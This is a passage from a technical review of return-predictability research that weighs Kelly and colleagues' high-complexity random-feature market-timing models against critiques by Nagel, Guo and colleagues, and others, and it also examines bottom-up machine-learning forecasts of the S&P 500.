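The proof assumes that the true coefficients never change, that shocks have constant variance, and that predictability is spread evenly over the features. Welch and Goyal's evidence of unstable coefficients seems to conflict with the first assumption, although using a short window reduces the problem. Each added feature must also capture part of the true relationship, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their results are "not a license to add arbitrary predictors". They also cite theoretical work showing that when features far outnumber observations, a regression on random features can recover only part of the true relationship.

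### Profits with a negative R²

Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested have a negative out-of-sample R², and many of them still make money. The reason is visible once the squared error is multiplied out. If r is the return and f is both the forecast and the position, then

average of (r − f)² = average of r² − 2 × average of (f × r) + average of f²

The middle term contains f × r, which is the strategy's return. Measured against zero, R² is therefore

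R² = (2 × average of (f × r) − average of f²) / average of r²

A strategy that uses the forecast f as its position makes money if the average of f × r is positive, where r is the return. R² is positive only if twice that average exceeds the average of f², so a strategy with large positions can make money even if R² is negative.

Suppose the market's expected return is +1% in half of all months and −1% in the other half, and the monthly surprise has a standard deviation of 5%. The average squared return is 1 + 25 = 26. Now suppose a forecaster always knows whether the expected return will be positive or negative but gets its size wrong.

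| Forecast | Average of f × r | Average of f² | R², % | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% (correct) | 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| ±2% | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| ±4% | 4 | 16 | −30.8 | 0.69 |

Forecasts that are four times too large are far less accurate than forecasting zero, but a strategy that trades in proportion to them has the same Sharpe ratio as one that uses the correct forecasts. Its returns are four times as large and four times as volatile, and an investor can offset both by investing a quarter as much.

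A constant scale error in the forecasts does not harm the strategy, but one that changes from month to month does. If the forecast is ±1% in half the months and ±7% in the other half, regardless of the size of the opportunity, its average size is still 4%, but the R² falls to −65% and the Sharpe ratio to 0.55. If noise also flips the sign of some forecasts, the profit itself shrinks. The unpenalised regressions on 15 predictors had hugely negative R² values, and with windows of 12 and 60 months they earned nothing. Profitability has to be judged from a strategy's returns, because R² can be negative whether or not the strategy makes money.

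This also limits Campbell and Thompson's formula, which turns an R² into a Sharpe ratio. Kelly and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the forecaster has the correct model and unlimited data. For an estimated model, the measured R² can understate the value of its forecasts.

### Predictability that nobody can learn

In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) extend this argument by asking how predictable returns would be to someone who knew the true relationship between the predictors and returns, given how badly an estimated model did.

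They start from the fact that many forecasts, including those from ridge regression, are weighted sums of past returns. Each past return contains a shock, so the forecast contains a weighted sum of old shocks. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², this adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error. The limits-to-learning gap, L, is that sum of squared weights averaged over the test months. In the simplest case, the historical average of n months, every weight is 1/n, so L is 1/n, which is the estimation error worked out earlier for a constant mean. A large model with a light penalty can have a far larger L, and anyone can compute it from the predictors alone.

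If returns were unpredictable, the model's R² against zero should be about −L. A better score means that some real signal must have offset part of the noise. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

For example, a model with L = 0.5 should score −50% if returns are unpredictable. If it scores −30%, the true R² is at least 0.2/1.5, or about 13%.

They apply the bound to Welch and Goyal's variables, fitting models with up to 20,000 random features on data from 1933–1989 and testing them on 1990–2024. They first subtract each variable's recent mean and the part predicted by its previous value. The two bounds come from two kinds of feature, one using tanh and the other ReLU, instead of sines and cosines. The last column gives the highest R² any of their models achieved in the test years.

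| Variable forecast | Lower bound, tanh, % | Lower bound, ReLU, % | Best R² achieved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market excess return | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 24 | 33 | 2 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 23 | 17 | 0 |
| Default yield spread | 27 | 4 | 14 |
| Treasury bill rate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ratio of dividends to earnings | 67 | 41 | 42 |

The bound is of some use for identifying which variables are predictable. Across all 14 variables, the tanh bound has a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² from the more flexible of the two model types. But the bound and the R² agree poorly for the market's return and the two valuation ratios, all of which depend on share prices.

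By Campbell and Thompson's formula, a monthly R² of 9% or 19% would give an investor an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 or 1.8, compared with 0.51 for the S&P 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this seriously challenges standard asset-pricing models.

The bound for the market may be too high. The reported figures are the largest across models with 100 to 20,000 features, so the 95% confidence level is overstated. The proof also assumes that the shocks are independent of the predictors at all dates. This is false for stock returns, since a surprise jump in prices lowers the dividend-price ratio in the same month and becomes the lagged return in the next. Chen and colleagues find that the bound works well in simulations with real predictors, but they generate the shocks independently of those predictors, so the simulations cannot detect this problem.

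The bound describes how well someone who already knew the true relationship could forecast, so it doesn't provide a forecast even if it is correct. A forecaster has to estimate that relationship from the same data that left existing models short of the bound. Chen and colleagues hope that better models will close part of this gap, and they suggest using the bound to choose which variables are worth further work. Their best R² for the market was 2%, from a model they picked after seeing the test results.

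Chen and colleagues show that if the true relationship is linear in the features and its coefficients are independent random draws from a normal distribution, no method can beat ridge regression with the right penalty. Any remaining predictability then exists but can't be captured until more data arrive, and they expect the gap between actual and achievable predictability to narrow only slowly as the data grow.

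## What the very large models do with their predictors

Kelly and colleagues fitted models with up to 12,000 features to as little as 12 months of data and still made money timing the market. They take this as evidence that a large model can learn how dividend ratios, interest rates and other predictors relate to later returns. Their critics think the method produces much the same trading rule whatever the data, and that this rule happened to be profitable for much of the twentieth century. This matters to investors because only a model that learns can adapt when the market changes.

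Nagel (2025) makes the most detailed case for the fixed rule in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, by working out how the forecast depends on each past return.

### A forecast made of past returns

A regression forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns used to fit the regression. For a 12-month window,

f = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

where r₁ is the latest return and r₁₂ the oldest. With more features than months and almost no penalty, the weights are themselves regression coefficients. They come from a regression that tries to reproduce today's 12,000 feature values from the feature values of the 12 past months. A month whose features resemble today's gets a large weight, so the return that followed it has a large influence on the forecast.

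Random Fourier features make this resemblance easy to calculate. Nagel draws on a mathematical result that, with enough random sines and cosines, the similarity of two months depends only on the original predictors. With Kelly and colleagues' settings it is close to

similarity = exp(−2d²)

where d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two months' 15 predictors. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and months with d² = 1 have a similarity of 0.14. Once there are enough features for this approximation to hold, adding more hardly changes the forecast. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, which follows the same 12-month procedure, settles on 600 features because the gains disappear beyond about 50 per month of data. Its full reference is *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025).

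Most of the predictors change slowly, so their values last month are nearly always closer to today's than their values a year ago. How close they are depends on how much the predictors have been moving. Suppose the predictors move like random walks, so that d² grows in proportion to the time between two months. In a calm period, d² might be 0.1 after one month, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three. If the predictors move twice as far each month in a turbulent period, every d² is four times as large.

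| Past month | Return that followed | Similarity, calm | Similarity, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month ago | +3% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Two months ago | −1% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Three months ago | +1% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Returns times similarities, added up | | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Under a heavy penalty, the weights are proportional to these similarities. The forecast gives the most weight to the latest return in both spells, and the position in the market is about twice as large in the calm one. With almost no penalty, the regression also gives less weight to months that resemble one another. In this example, the latest return gets a weight of 0.82 or 0.45, depending on the spell, and the older two get zero.

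The actual weights are more spread out because Kelly and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window. Nagel finds that this in effect adds a component with some weight on every month. On average over the real data, the latest return gets the most weight and older ones get progressively less. Nagel calls the resulting strategy volatility-timed momentum because it buys after recent gains and takes smaller positions as the predictors' variance rises.

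The past returns play no part in setting the weights, but the same is true of any ordinary regression, which can still learn from the data. With decades of data and a high dividend-price ratio today, a regression puts positive weight on months when the ratio was also high and little or negative weight on months when it was low. The forecast then goes up if the high-ratio months had better returns and down if they had worse ones. Nagel accepts that the large model would do something similar with a long history, by finding earlier periods that looked like the present and averaging what followed. A 12-month window rarely contains such a period, because the dividend-price ratio barely moves within it, and the closest match is usually the latest month.

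### A rule with no regression in it

If this account is right, a simple rule should do about as well as a model with 12,000 features. Nagel's rule takes a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with weights falling linearly from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides it by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the same months. It uses no estimated relationship between the predictors and returns. The table compares the rule with the 12,000-feature model fitted with almost no penalty, and with a version that computes the similarities directly instead of using the features. Alphas are measured against the market, plus a second control where the table names one.

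| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic of alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Similarities computed directly | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| Simple rule | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| 12,000 features, also controlling for the direct version | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 12,000 features, also controlling for the simple rule | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The direct version accounts for the large model's whole alpha. The simple rule accounts for about two-thirds of it, and the rest is statistically insignificant. Nearly all the gains of the three strategies came before the 1970s. The simple rule also cuts its position ahead of recessions, a behavior Kelly and colleagues had said their model learned. Nagel attributes this to predictors becoming more volatile around recessions, which shrinks the weights automatically.

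Nagel's figure for the large model is a little below the one Kelly and colleagues published (0.30, with a t-statistic of 2.8) because they divided each return by the market's recent volatility and Nagel did not. This scaling can create predictability by itself. If the expected return never changes but volatility does, the expected return per unit of volatility is high in calm periods and low in turbulent ones. A model can then forecast scaled returns even if it cannot forecast the returns themselves. Nagel estimates that this effect produces a monthly R² of about 0.43%, although removing it lowers the alpha only modestly.

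Malamud and Kelly object that Nagel distilled the simple rule from their model after seeing how the model behaved. That would be a good objection if Nagel had claimed that an investor in 1940 could have thought of the rule, but it is weaker against an argument about how the model works. If a rule takes nearly the same positions without ever relating the predictors to returns, the model probably gains little from relating them.

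Malamud and Kelly also argue that strategies based on the predictors' volatility are a better economic summary of the model than volatility-timed momentum. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, tested a strategy that ignores past returns and takes a position inversely proportional to the predictors' variance. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 from 1931 to 2020 and a significant alpha (t = 2.1). Some of the model's profit may well have come from holding more stock when the economic series were less volatile. But this strategy is also a fixed rule, and its alpha since 1975 is close to zero (t = 0.2).

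### Tests on altered data

Nagel then changed the data to see whether the model would adapt. In one test, described in the introduction to the June 2025 draft, artificial shocks make the market's returns tend to reverse. Good months are then more often followed by bad ones, so a momentum strategy should lose money, and a model that learned from the data should stop following one. The large model kept buying after gains. Its information ratio was −0.19 (t = −1.8), compared with −0.43 (t = −4.1) for the simple rule.

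양 (2025) covers the exchange in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of seminar slides from a financial engineering laboratory. Malamud and Kelly reply that a model naturally misses the pattern if only the returns change and the predictors stay the same. Nagel answers that last month's market return is one of the 15 predictors, so the model had the input it needed to detect a reversal.

No method could reliably detect this reversal in a year of data, however, so the model's failure to detect it is little evidence about large models in particular. The added shocks have a standard deviation of about 10% a month, twice the market's own, and the formula for the artificial series implies a correlation of only about −0.12 to −0.15 between returns one or two months apart. A correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.29. The more useful result is that the model lost money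 instead of earning nothing. A forecaster with no evidence either way would have taken no consistent side, whereas the model's positions were built to follow recent gains.

Malamud and Kelly ran a placebo test of their own. They generated fake predictors that were as persistent as the real ones and as correlated with one another, but unrelated to returns. The model could not forecast returns with them, which suggests that the real predictors contain useful information.

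In the August 2025 version, Nagel points out that the fake predictors had constant volatility. A strategy built on them could therefore produce momentum but not volatility timing, and would have earned less than one built on the real predictors even if the model never learned anything. Nagel's alternative preserves each predictor's calm and turbulent periods. It splits every monthly change into a part explained by the predictor's previous value and a surprise, then flips the sign of each surprise with probability one half. An unexpected rise in interest rates, for example, either stays as it was or becomes an unexpected fall of the same size. The resulting series are as persistent and volatile as the originals, but the direction of each surprise is random and so can't help predict returns.

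With these scrambled predictors, the model's information ratio was 0.23 (t = 2.2), compared with 0.26 with the real ones. Nagel acknowledges that scrambling preserves the size of the surprises, so a flexible model might still learn from predictor volatility. For a 12-month window, the test rules out that much of the profit came from the direction in which dividend ratios, inflation or interest rates moved. This is the strongest piece of evidence in the dispute, because it uses the real returns and responds to the placebo test with a test of the same kind.

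### How much a year of data could teach

Nagel also asks how much a large model could earn by learning, under assumptions close to those of Kelly and colleagues' theory. In this setup, returns depend on P independent features, each with a small coefficient. The forecaster knows which features matter but has to estimate the coefficients from 12 months of data.

In Kelly and colleagues' calibration, the attainable annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.17 with 120 features (0.05 a month), 0.06 with 1,200 and 0.017 with 12,000. Even with no noise, so that someone who knew the coefficients could forecast every return exactly, the 12,000-feature model reaches only about 0.10. Kelly and colleagues' actual strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio above 0.4 and an information ratio of about 0.3.

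Twelve observations can determine at most 12 combinations of the 12,000 coefficients, and the other 11,988 remain unknown however clean the data are. The economist Hasan Fallahgoul also concluded, using learning theory, that samples of this size are too small for a model to learn complex relationships.

Nagel's assumption that the features are independent is unrealistic, since all 12,000 come from 15 predictors. If the true relationship involved only a few combinations of them, it would be easier to learn. But Kelly and colleagues found that performance keeps improving well beyond 120 features, which under their theory means the true relationship is complex. They can't easily claim both that it is complex enough to need thousands of features and that a year of data is enough to learn it.

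Chen, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues make the difficulty worse with their limits-to-learning argument, which is that weak forecasts result from a shortage of data.

### A large model with nothing to learn

Guo and colleagues study the same model through double descent, the fall in forecast errors once parameters outnumber observations. They ask what this pattern looks like if the true model is a constant plus noise, so the features have no forecasting power.

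In that case, the ridgeless model's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance σ² by

σ² / (γ − 1)

where γ is the number of parameters per observation and is above 1. The formula assumes large samples and independent features. By Nagel's counting argument, if there were a true signal spread over all the features, the model would recover a share 1/γ of it.

| Parameters per observation, γ | Features with 12 months of data | Extra error from noise | Share of a true signal recovered |
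|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 13 | 10σ² | 91% |
| 2 | 24 | σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.1% |

At γ = 1.1 the model's squared error is eleven times that of a forecaster who knows the true mean, and at γ = 2 it is twice that forecaster's error. At γ = 1,000 the two errors are almost equal. A researcher who plotted these errors would see forecasts improve steadily as the model grew, even though the data contain no signal. The largest model forecasts well because its forecasts barely respond to the features.

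Under the same assumptions, the two columns together imply that a ridgeless model with more features than observations has a smaller squared error than a constant forecast only if more than half of the monthly variation in returns is predictable. Even optimistic estimates for the stock market are a few percent. Kelly and colleagues would answer that a strategy can make money with a negative R², which is true, but then the falling error curve adds little evidence for their case.

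With the right penalty, a large model can get some benefit from a weak signal. For independent features, the best penalty is γσ² divided by the variance of the predictable part. It grows as the signal gets weaker, and Guo and colleagues prove that with no signal it is infinite. An infinite penalty sets every coefficient except the constant to zero, so the forecast is just the average return in the window. For a monthly R² of 0.5% and γ = 1,000, the formula gives a penalty of about 200,000, whereas the largest that Kelly and colleagues tried was 1,000.

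This result also bears on an argument in the slides by Kelly and colleagues, that a small model is preferable only if it is correctly specified and that no model ever is. If returns have no usable link to the predictors, the model with only a constant is correctly specified. The general argument for complexity cannot settle whether this is true of the stock market, because that is an empirical question.

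#### Counting the parameters that matter

Both sides accept that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how flexible a penalised model is. Malamud and Kelly distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity, and Guo and colleagues use a standard measure of the latter, effective degrees of freedom:

EDF = 1 + Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + z)

Here z is the penalty, dⱼ² measures how much the features vary along independent direction j in the window, and the 1 is for the constant. Each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter, close to one if its variation is large relative to the penalty and close to zero if it is small. An ordinary regression on 15 predictors and a constant has 16 effective degrees of freedom, while a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has about one.

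With 12 months of data, centred features can vary in at most 11 directions, so a 12,000-feature model has no more than 12 effective degrees of freedom even without a penalty, although it has 800 times as many features as the regression on the 15 predictors. Malamud and Kelly's title phrase, "the virtue of complexity", is therefore easy to misread. The large number of features determines the shape of the weights on past returns, but it does not increase the number of things the model can learn from them.

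### The contest with a trailing average

Guo and colleagues then ran the model on the real data with two changes. They included a constant, which Kelly and colleagues had left out, and averaged the forecasts from 100 random sets of features before trading on them. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for 12-month windows. The last two columns give the t-statistics of the alpha for the whole period, with and without the trailing average strategy as an extra control.

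| Strategy | Sharpe, 1931–1974 | Sharpe, 1975–2020 | Sharpe, 1931–2020 | t, against the market | t, also against the trailing average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | | |
| 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| 12,000 features, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, penalty of 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
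| 12,000 features, penalty from cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

The large models beat the market before 1975 and did much worse afterwards. Their returns are very close to those of a strategy that sets its position equal to the average return of the last 12 months. With a penalty of 1,000, the correlation is 0.97, and the models' alpha is no longer significant after controlling for the simple strategy. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found a similar correlation, 0.975, between heavily penalised forecasts and the 12-month moving average of returns.

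The benchmark that Guo and colleagues call the historical average covers only the past 12 months of returns, whereas Welch and Goyal's uses all past data. A 12-month average changes a lot from month to month, and a strategy that follows it is a momentum strategy. It is also a noisy forecast and therefore easy to beat. When Guo and colleagues conclude that the large model "collapses" to the historical average, they therefore mean that it turns into momentum, which is close to what Nagel says. The two critiques differ mainly over whether volatility timing adds anything. Nagel's rule has a correlation of 0.66 with the 12-month average strategy, and no significant alpha once Guo and colleagues control for that strategy (t = 0.3).

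The name also obscures a gap in their explanation. If expected returns were constant and the features useless, the model's forecasts would shrink towards an average, but that average would have no timing ability. Yet from 1931 to 1974 it had an alpha with a t-statistic of 3.0. Useless predictors explain why the large model resembles momentum, but not why momentum in the market was profitable before 1975, which may have been luck or a real feature of those decades.

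#### Choosing the penalty, and scrambling the months

An investor has to choose the penalty before seeing the results, so Guo and colleagues also chose it each month from past data. The median choice left about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, and in 48% of months the chosen penalty was the largest available, one billion. They take this to suggest that the features have little to contribute.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The procedure fits the model on the first 11 months of a 12-month window and checks it on the last, so the choice of penalty depends on a single return. Market returns vary far more than the forecasts under different penalties do, so the actual return will usually lie above or below all of them. The procedure then often picks the penalty with the highest or lowest forecast, and it would probably choose an extreme penalty frequently even if a modest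 signal existed. The proof that cross-validation finds the best penalty applies to large samples.

The block-randomisation test is more convincing. For each forecast, Guo and colleagues replaced the features with those from a random run of consecutive months elsewhere in the sample and left the returns unchanged, repeating the exercise 100 times. The swapped features look realistic but come from the wrong period. The Sharpe ratio with the real features, 0.43, was at the 33rd percentile of the scrambled results, the alpha against the market was at the 8th, and the alpha after controlling for the trailing average was at the 3rd. So the real predictors did slightly worse than the scrambled ones. The scrambled versions also had a significant alpha against the market (a median t-statistic of 2.88), because the model includes a constant, which keeps the 12-month average in the forecast even when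 the features are scrambled.

### Averages over random features, and noisy predictors

Other critics object that Kelly and colleagues measured performance by averaging the Sharpe ratios from 1,000 sets of random features. The finance professor Jonathan Berk complained in 2023 that no investor could have earned that average. Nagel finds that the largest models' weights on past returns barely change from one random draw to the next, so the objection hardly matters for those models.

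Daniel Buncic of Stockholm University averaged the 1,000 forecasts first and then measured the combined forecast's performance, as an investor would. Small models then did much better, and performance no longer rose steadily with model size. In that version, which also includes a constant, the simplest models had higher Sharpe ratios than the more complex ones.

Malamud and Kelly reply that the average of many small models is itself a large model. If each model uses two random features, the average of 1,000 such forecasts is a single forecast based on 2,000 features, and averaging keeps its coefficients small. They also argue for a virtue of "ensemble" complexity, the benefit of combining many models. The algebra is correct, so Buncic's result is not evidence for a truly small model. But the reply weakens the evidence from the original charts, where performance appears to rise with the number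 of parameters partly because relying on a single random draw badly hurt only the small models.

According to 양, Malamud and Kelly add that simple models may have higher Sharpe ratios but have much lower information ratios. Their original results support this for windows of 60 and 120 months, but not for 12 months, where the penalised regression on the 15 predictors had a slightly higher information ratio than the largest model.

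In a 2025 working paper, Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi show that if the predictors contain measurement error, the theoretical Sharpe ratio can fall as the model grows. They reproduce the decline by adding noise to the real data. Malamud and Kelly respond that this is a special case of their own theory, that enough noise will make any model fail, and that the results with artificial noise contradict those from the actual data. Their reply seems adequate on this point, because Cartea and colleagues establish a condition under which complexity hurts, but the decline does not appear with the actual predictors, whatever errors those contain.

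### The missing constant and longer windows

The most important disagreement is about the constant that Kelly and colleagues left out of their regression. Malamud and Kelly say that leaving it out loses little, because the average monthly return is close to zero (0.007), and that including it would make the model follow momentum. Guo and colleagues answer that the model forecasts scaled returns, whose average is 0.16 standard deviations a month, with a t-statistic of 5.

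Guo and colleagues are right about the size. A monthly return of 0.7% is small next to a typical monthly movement but amounts to an annual Sharpe ratio of more than 0.5, about as much as the disputed strategies can earn. Malamud and Kelly are right that a constant estimated from 12 months brings in momentum. A constant estimated from all past data would avoid both problems.

Even without a constant, the regression can combine its features into something that acts like one. The slow predictors barely move in a 12-month window, so many of the features are nearly constant too. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's mean to prevent this, the Sharpe ratio of the 12-month ridgeless model fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

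Their appendix repeats the comparison for longer windows, where the evidence against the large models is less clear. Each cell of the table gives two t-statistics for the ridgeless model's alpha over the whole period. The first is against the market, and the second also controls for a trailing average over the same window.

| Window | With a constant | Without a constant, as in the original | Without a constant, features centred |
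|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.18, then 1.46 | 2.96, then 1.88 | 1.67, then 1.45 |
| 60 months | 1.98, then 1.94 | 2.76, then 2.64 | 1.96, then 1.94 |
| 120 months | 2.75, then 2.25 | 2.89, then 2.63 | 2.33, then 2.24 |

With the original method, the trailing average explains only part of the alpha for the 12-month window and almost none for the 60- and 120-month windows. The correlation between the two strategies' returns is about 0.4 for 12 months and under 0.3 for the longer windows. In Guo and colleagues' main results the returns are nearly identical, mostly because of the constant they added.

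The longer windows are also a problem for Nagel, who states that the model produces volatility-timed momentum with 60- and 120-month windows as well. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Nagel's simple rule has no significant alpha at those lengths (t = 0.9 and 0.6), so it can't account for most of the model's alpha there.

In the block-randomisation test for 120 months, the model with the real features had a higher R² and a more significant alpha against the market than all 100 scrambled versions. Its alpha after controlling for the trailing average, the measure that Guo and colleagues emphasise, ranked only at the 74th percentile. All the R² values round to zero at two decimal places, so any information in the predictors is slight. Still, this is the only result in the debate in which real predictors clearly beat fake ones.

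Guo and colleagues give several reasons for discounting the longer windows. With a constant, the alpha is not significant in either half of the sample. Its t-statistic falls to 1.89 when the penalty is chosen using past data, and a researcher who tries three windows and many penalties will find some significant results by luck. Even without a constant, the strategies had Sharpe ratios of about 0.4 for 60 and 120 months, versus about 0.55 for the market, so they are useful only in combination with it. By the usual formula, an investor who had known the best mix in advance could have raised the Sharpe ratio from about 0.54 to 0.62 by adding the 60-month strategy, before trading costs.

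If the model were learning from its predictors, more data should help, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Kelly and colleagues got their highest Sharpe ratio with only 12 months of training data. When Guo and colleagues trained the model on all data since 1930, it had no significant alpha after 1975. Nagel contrasts this with a study by Kelly, Malamud and two co-authors that applies the same kind of features to individual stocks. In that study, a 30-year training window gives much higher Sharpe ratios than a one-year window, which Nagel takes as a sign that those models pick up real patterns across stocks.

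Shifting relationships between predictors and returns could also explain why longer windows do worse for the market. But this explanation requires the relationship to be complex enough to need thousands of features, stable enough to learn, and so short-lived that ten years of data are worse than one.

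## Whether gains across stocks carry over to the market

A model can rank stocks well without being able to forecast the market, even though the market's return is the weighted average of its stocks' returns. This is mostly because ranking requires predicting only how stocks' returns differ from one another, while forecasting the market requires predicting their average. Researchers have tried several ways of using stock-level information to forecast the market, with conflicting results.

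### The market's part and the stock's own part

Each stock's excess return in a month consists of the market's return and the stock's own part:

rᵢ = m + dᵢ

Here m is the size-weighted average return of all stocks, and dᵢ is the amount by which stock i beat or trailed it. Weighted by size, the dᵢ always add up to zero. A model's forecast for each stock splits in the same way into a forecast for the market, f, and a forecast for the stock's own part, gᵢ. In the size-weighted average of the squared errors the cross terms cancel, which leaves

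average of (rᵢ − f − gᵢ)² = (m − f)² + average of (dᵢ − gᵢ)²

Ranking stocks uses only the differences between their forecasts. Adding one percentage point to every stock's forecast raises the market forecast by one point but doesn't change the ranking or any long-short portfolio built on it.

Stocks also respond to the market by different amounts. A stock's beta is the percentage it typically moves when the market moves by 1%. A long-short portfolio keeps a small exposure to the market if its two sides have different betas. If the stocks it buys have a beta of 1.2 and those it sells short have a beta of 1.0, it loses 2% when the market falls 10%.

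Market movements also account for only about a tenth of a stock's variance if the stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 15% and the market's has one of 4.78%. The fit of a model that minimises stock-level errors therefore depends mostly on the other nine-tenths. The average level of returns still affects R² when the benchmark is a forecast of zero. If stocks earned 0.65% a month on average, forecasting 0.65% for every stock in every month would give an R² of about 0.19%, nearly half the best network's 0.40%, without distinguishing between stocks.

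### One market return a month

The thirty test years of Gu and colleagues contain roughly two million stock returns but only 360 market returns. The extra data help when an input differs between stocks, because each month then provides thousands of comparisons. They don't help when the input is the same for every stock, as the Treasury bill rate is. Suppose a researcher has N stocks every month and regresses all their returns on the bill rate xₜ. The slope is

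Σₜ Σᵢ (xₜ − x̄) rᵢₜ / Σₜ Σᵢ (xₜ − x̄)² = N Σₜ (xₜ − x̄) r̄ₜ / (N Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²)

where r̄ₜ is the average stock's return in month t. The N cancels, and the result is exactly the slope from regressing the average return on the bill rate. Six thousand stocks provide no more information about the bill rate's link with the market than a single index does.

The return gap between high-beta and low-beta stocks is a noisy guide to the market's premium. The gap should be wider on average when investors demand a higher premium for market risk. But the actual gap in any month is mostly the difference in betas times the market's actual return, so it contains the same unpredictable shock as the index, and adding stocks does not average that shock away.

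### What ranked inputs leave out

The monthly ranks from −1 to 1 that Gu and colleagues use in place of the raw characteristics remove each characteristic's general level. In this made-up example, five stocks have very different past returns in a boom and after a crash:

| | Stock A | Stock B | Stock C | Stock D | Stock E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-year return, boom | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% | −10% | 12% |
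| Scaled rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Past-year return, after a crash | −5% | −20% | −30% | −40% | −55% | −30% |
| Scaled rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The ranks are identical in the two months, so a model that uses only the ranks cannot distinguish a boom from a crash. Likewise, if every company's book value doubles relative to its price, no rank changes, although the market's book-to-market ratio, as Welch and Goyal measure it, would double.

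Gu and colleagues' models use economic variables only in products with the ranked stock characteristics. Each economic variable has the same value for every stock in a given month, and the ranks average zero across stocks, so the products also average zero. A linear model's average forecast across all stocks therefore stays the same until the next yearly refit, except for slow changes in the mix of industries.

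The forecast for the S&P 500 can change over time because it is a size-weighted index of large companies. If it held the 500 largest of 6,200 stocks, their size ranks would all lie between about 0.84 and 1, so size times the Treasury bill rate would be nearly the bill rate itself. The index forecast can also change when large companies move up or down the rankings relative to small ones, for example after a year in which they had higher returns. Trees and networks can respond to changes in how characteristics combine, but these changes are mostly slow, so large monthly movements in the market forecast must come mainly from the eight economic variables.

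These eight are the dividend-price, earnings-price and book-to-market ratios, net issuance, the Treasury bill rate, the term spread, the default spread and the market's recent volatility. Welch and Goyal tested all of them as predictors, mostly without success. In the three-layer network, the book-to-market ratio accounts for 28% of the eight variables' combined importance, net issuance for 20% and the bill rate for 18%. Gu and colleagues measure importance by how much the stock-level fit worsens without the variable, so these shares also reflect differences between stocks. For example, the network predicts a larger return advantage for small companies when the market's book-to-market ratio is high. In forecasts of the market itself, the ratio's coefficient fell almost to zero in the second half of Welch and colleagues' data.

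### The bottom-up forecast of the S&P 500

Gu and colleagues build a bottom-up forecast of the index by multiplying each stock's forecast by its weight and adding up the results. The table gives the monthly out-of-sample R² for the S&P 500 from 1987 to 2016. The last column gives the gain in annual Sharpe ratio from timing the index with the forecasts instead of holding it throughout.

| Model | R² for the index, % | Gain in Sharpe ratio |
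|---|---|---|
| Regression on three characteristics | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Partial least squares | −0.86 | 0.05 |
| Elastic net | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Curves for each input, no interactions | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| Boosted trees | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| Network, one layer | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| Network, three layers | 1.80 | 0.26 |
| Network, five layers | 1.17 | 0.19 |

How good 1.80% is depends on the benchmark. The index had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 in those years, so a constant forecast equal to the period's true mean would have scored about 2.1% against a benchmark of zero. The historical average would have scored about 1.9%, because estimating the mean from 358 or more past months lowers the score by about 0.2 points. If the benchmark was zero, the best network only matched the historical average. If it was the historical average, the network's 1.80% is nearly twice the 0.97%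 that Campbell and Thompson got from the ten-year earnings yield.

Gu and colleagues do not name the benchmark for these results. Their R² formula uses zero as the benchmark, but it applies to individual stocks, and in the same passage they call the historical average sensible for an aggregate index. They also report that penalised linear models failed to beat "naive constant forecasts" of the S&P 500, a phrase that could mean zero or the historical average.

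The paper's own numbers suggest that its scores for the index are measured against the historical average, not zero. The regression on three characteristics uses no economic variables, so its forecast for the index should hardly change from month to month. Measured against zero, a steady forecast of k times the true mean scores (2k − k²) × 2.1%, so even half the true mean would score about 1.6%. To score −0.22%, the forecast would have to be slightly negative or more than twice the true mean.

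Gu and colleagues sorted stocks into ten groups by this regression's forecasts. The average forecast was −0.17% in the lowest group, 0.17% in the second lowest, and 1.21% and 1.51% in the top two. A slightly negative forecast for the index is unlikely, because nearly all the large companies would have to be in the two lowest groups. A forecast of twice the true mean is also unlikely, because they would have to be in the two highest. A steady forecast that is a little off would score slightly below zero against the historical average, as the regression's index forecast did.

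The R² of 1.80% is imprecise even when measured against the historical average. If a forecast's true R² were that size, its monthly advantage in squared error would have a standard deviation of about 27% of the return variance. Over 360 months, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is only a little more than one standard error above zero. The annual version of the test gives an R² of 15.7%, but it contains only thirty separate years.

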